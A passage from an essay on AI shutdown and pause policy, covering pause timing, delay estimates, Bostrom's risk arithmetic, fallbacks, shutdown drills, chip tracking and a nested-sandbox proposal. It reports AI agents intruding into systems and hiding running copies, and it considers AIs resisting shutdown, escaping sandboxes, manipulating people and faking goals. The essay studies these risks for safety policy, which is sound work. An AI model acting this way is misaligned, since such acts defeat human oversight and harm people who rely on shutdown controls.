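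A late pause has to happen when pausing is most difficult, because the AI is then most valuable and its developer has most to lose. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, an early six-month pause removes a tenth of the remaining risk each month, and a late pause of the same length removes three-tenths each month because researchers have better models to study. The early pause would reduce the risk to 10.6%, and the late one would reduce it to 2.4%. Compared with an early pause that is certain to happen, a late one is the better plan only if it has at least a 53% chance of happening in time.

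Disagreements about when to pause are therefore often about politics. A pause on the eve of superintelligence would bring the larger benefit, so it is worth waiting for if governments will be able to stop a race between companies at that point. Someone who doubts that they will should favor the smaller benefit of pausing now. The choice would matter less if one pause made another more likely, and more if governments could expect to get only one.

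Amodei's reason for opposing a pause in 2023 now also supports slowing down. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can therefore make good use of extra time without waiting for the most capable AI.

### How much does slowing down achieve?

Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping, and his September essay gives two reasons. AI began advancing much faster in the summer as it took on more of the work of building its successors. He also fears that within six to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could hijack machines across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because this is a forecast, acting on it means acting before the need is proved. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly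 reduce the danger.

In a November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that a six-week delay would move the pretraining of the company's next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the work further if necessary. Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of this idea.

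Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of estimates could share mistakes. The table gives Lifland's medians and Gould and Bostock's headline figures. The figures for waiting periods assume that developers observe them throughout the takeoff.

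| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
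| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Holding up pretraining for six weeks causes a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for a year or two.

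The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost laughable. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland thinks the short wait is worth having, partly as practice, since a company that has observed a 14-day wait will find it easier to observe a longer one.

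However, days of delay are a poor measure of the six-week postponement's value. If Anthropic uses the time to stop thieves from copying its next model, a later order to withdraw that model will still work. This is the preparation that raises F in the two-period example. It could be worth far more than two or three days of delay, or nothing if the security work fails, and nobody outside the company can yet tell which.

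Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, so they should be able to check the training schedule, if the company lets them publish what they find.

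In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A different commenter on the post used numbers to argue against stopping alone. If Anthropic believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, withdrawing from the race makes a good outcome less likely. The logic is sound, but every company can make the same argument, and they can't all be the safest. The argument also doesn't apply to a pause that binds every company, because no rival would take the place of one that stopped.

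### What if delay costs lives?

Bostrom makes the strongest case for haste. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will eventually do so.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Launching it raises life expectancy if

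(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't offer this as a recommendation, because the calculation leaves out the choice of waiting for AI to become safer. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%.

In Bostrom's model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, so about 2.5% die each year. A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 18%. A six-week delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. If safety researchers can reduce the risk by more than that, his approach supports a pause. In many of his tables, a pause is the best choice, usually for less than ten years, unless the initial risk is so low that waiting gains little.

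People who disagree with Bostrom about early restraint mostly expect safety research to take longer, or they count people who haven't been born yet. He deliberately counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives too. The best launch date differs even among people alive now. Someone aged 85 or gravely ill has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait.

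One of Bostrom's more elaborate calculations adds safety tests whose results arrive during the pause. The best plan then is to release the AI if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, with no release date fixed in advance. This recovers the option value in Arrow and Fisher's example, but only if the developer is still able and willing to hold the AI back when bad results come in.

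### Safe fallbacks

The hospitals and their developer would choose a safe fallback in advance, such as last year's model. If the scheduling agent started to disobey staff, the developer would send the hospitals' requests to the older model, with instructions that suit it. Extra staff would check the older model's bookings until the newer one was safe to use again. Hospitals already keep generators for power cuts on the same principle.

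A fallback lowers C, and with it the evidence needed to warrant a shutdown. It also shortens the execution lag, because nobody has to spend seven months replacing a system, as the Pentagon did. In the two-period example, a fallback that reduced the loss caused by a later stop from 6 to 2 would lower the average loss by 0.4.

The fallback would save more if the cost of stopping the system made ministers reluctant to act. Suppose this reluctance causes half of the failures at F = 0.6. If the fallback removed it, F would rise to 0.8 and the expected cost of waiting would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. Preparing for the loss of a system can therefore make ministers more willing to stop it and reduce the harm from stopping it.

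The costs include servers for the older model, regular testing, and staff who can do the work that model can't. Companies have little reason to pay for all of this themselves, since much of the benefit goes to other people. The AI Kill Switch Act would only have the Secretary consider requiring it.

Fallbacks fail if the older model has the same fault as the new one. They can also fail if the hospitals change their booking software and forget to update the connection to the old model, or redesign their work around something it can't do. If thousands of customers switch at once, the developer may not have enough machines running the older model, though it could reload some that had been running the withdrawn one. Attackers will also have had longer to find the old model's weaknesses.

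### Rehearsing a shutdown

People who have never switched a system off are likely to be slow when they first need to. Drills shorten the decision lag because officials learn who gives the order and what it covers. They also shorten the execution lag because engineers find out which machines they forgot. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running copy of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and a drill a month earlier might have uncovered the copy its staff missed. Drills would also measure C directly, which surveys of AI use can't do.

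The software industry has a precedent. In 2011 Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of the company's own servers at random. Engineers have to build services that keep running when this happens. The program runs during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any service that fails.

An hour-long shutdown drill every month would make an AI service unavailable for 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of the time. Hospital managers would worry less about the lost hours than about the risk of harming a patient, so they might start with the system that writes letters and not include the one that adjusts drug doses until they had a proven replacement.

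A drill can easily give false confidence. If staff know the date, they can bring in extra people and put work off until the next day. A one-hour drill also reveals little about a month without the system. Drills involve a cooperative developer and a system that doesn't resist, so they don't test how officials would cope with hidden copies. An AI that could read the reports on a drill might also learn which machines people had overlooked.

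### Tracking chips

A shutdown of all frontier development would require governments to know where the chips are. Barnett wants new AI chips to confirm their location securely or stop working. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

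Barnett also suggests limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and encouraging them to rent computing power online instead. They could still use AI, while the chips stayed in a few large data centres that inspectors could find. Governments could check declared sites against satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records.

Tracking chips shortens the time needed to carry out a worldwide halt and makes the halt more likely to work, which keeps a halt feasible for longer. It doesn't speed up detection of a dangerous model, because a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is running. Better monitoring of workloads might speed up detection, but it would have to withstand tampering by governments.

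Technology that disables a chip when it can't confirm its location would probably be cheap compared with the chip itself, but the political drawbacks are greater. Small companies would lose the independence that comes from owning their machines, and armies would object to revealing where they keep theirs. Countries would also have to trust whoever controlled the servers, who could turn off their chips.

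Tracking can fail in several ways. Chips already sold don't have the location system, and smuggled ones leave no formal records. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer the server from another location. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so announcing strict controls several years ahead could make the problem worse.

The number of chips that inspectors can't account for can rise even as their share of the total falls. Suppose inspectors can't account for 2% of the world's ten million suitable chips. If they halve that share to 1% while the total grows to 40 million, the number of missing chips doubles from 200,000 to 400,000. The number matters more than the share, because how many chips a secret developer needs for a training run doesn't depend on how many exist elsewhere.

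### Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

Most ways of keeping a shutdown possible assume that the AI might resist. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea of removing its motive to resist by giving it the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't achieve that.

An AI whose main goal is to be off would have no reason to resist being shut down. The difficulty is getting it to keep working until it becomes dangerous.

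Conitzer proposes placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is weak enough that an AI with any ability that worried its developers could break out. Just outside the inner sandbox is a simple, reliable off-switch. A dangerous AI breaks out and presses the switch, but a harmless AI can't reach it and so does its work instead.

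For example, if an AI's main goal is to be shut down, the developer could set up a public website that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits. The AI could then achieve its goal immediately if it gained unrestricted internet access or learned to manipulate a person into visiting the site. The developer could also set puzzles that require a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and solving them could shut the AI down before it became able to manipulate its users.

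The proposal could cut the detection lag and the decision lag to almost nothing, because nobody would have to notice the danger or agree to order a shutdown. It would also reduce how much the AI adds to its own defensive power, but it would do nothing about owners or governments that wanted to keep the AI running.

Conitzer shows that the method would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

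- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, developers will always see an AI switch itself off before they can build a dangerous one, and they will go no further. Conitzer says these assumptions are strong, and rapid progress makes the one about testing especially doubtful. Suppose the inner sandbox opens at an ability score of 60 and danger begins at 100. If each generation scores 50% more than the last, developers might go from 50 to 75 and see the AI shut itself down. But if each generation doubles the score, they could go straight from 50 to 100 and miss the warning.

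The AI might also pursue shutdown in harmful ways. It could build other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or make large changes in the world to prepare for its shutdown. An AI too weak to reach the switch might misbehave so that people would switch it off. Training might also produce a system that only appears to have the intended goal, or one that insists on finishing its secondary task before shutting down.

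The method would have some drawbacks even if it worked as planned. The AI might waste time trying to escape, though Conitzer expects developers could get it to give up quickly and start work. If a powerful AI that would have been safe shut itself down, people would also lose its benefits. And if an AI kept shutting itself down, a company under pressure from rivals could strengthen the inner sandbox each time until the AI was dangerous and still couldn't reach the button.

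A system could also run for years, long enough for hospitals and power companies to depend on it, and then find a way to reach the switch and switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Going back to a slightly weaker model might not help, because if the solution came from a widely publicised discovery, the older model could use it to switch itself off too.
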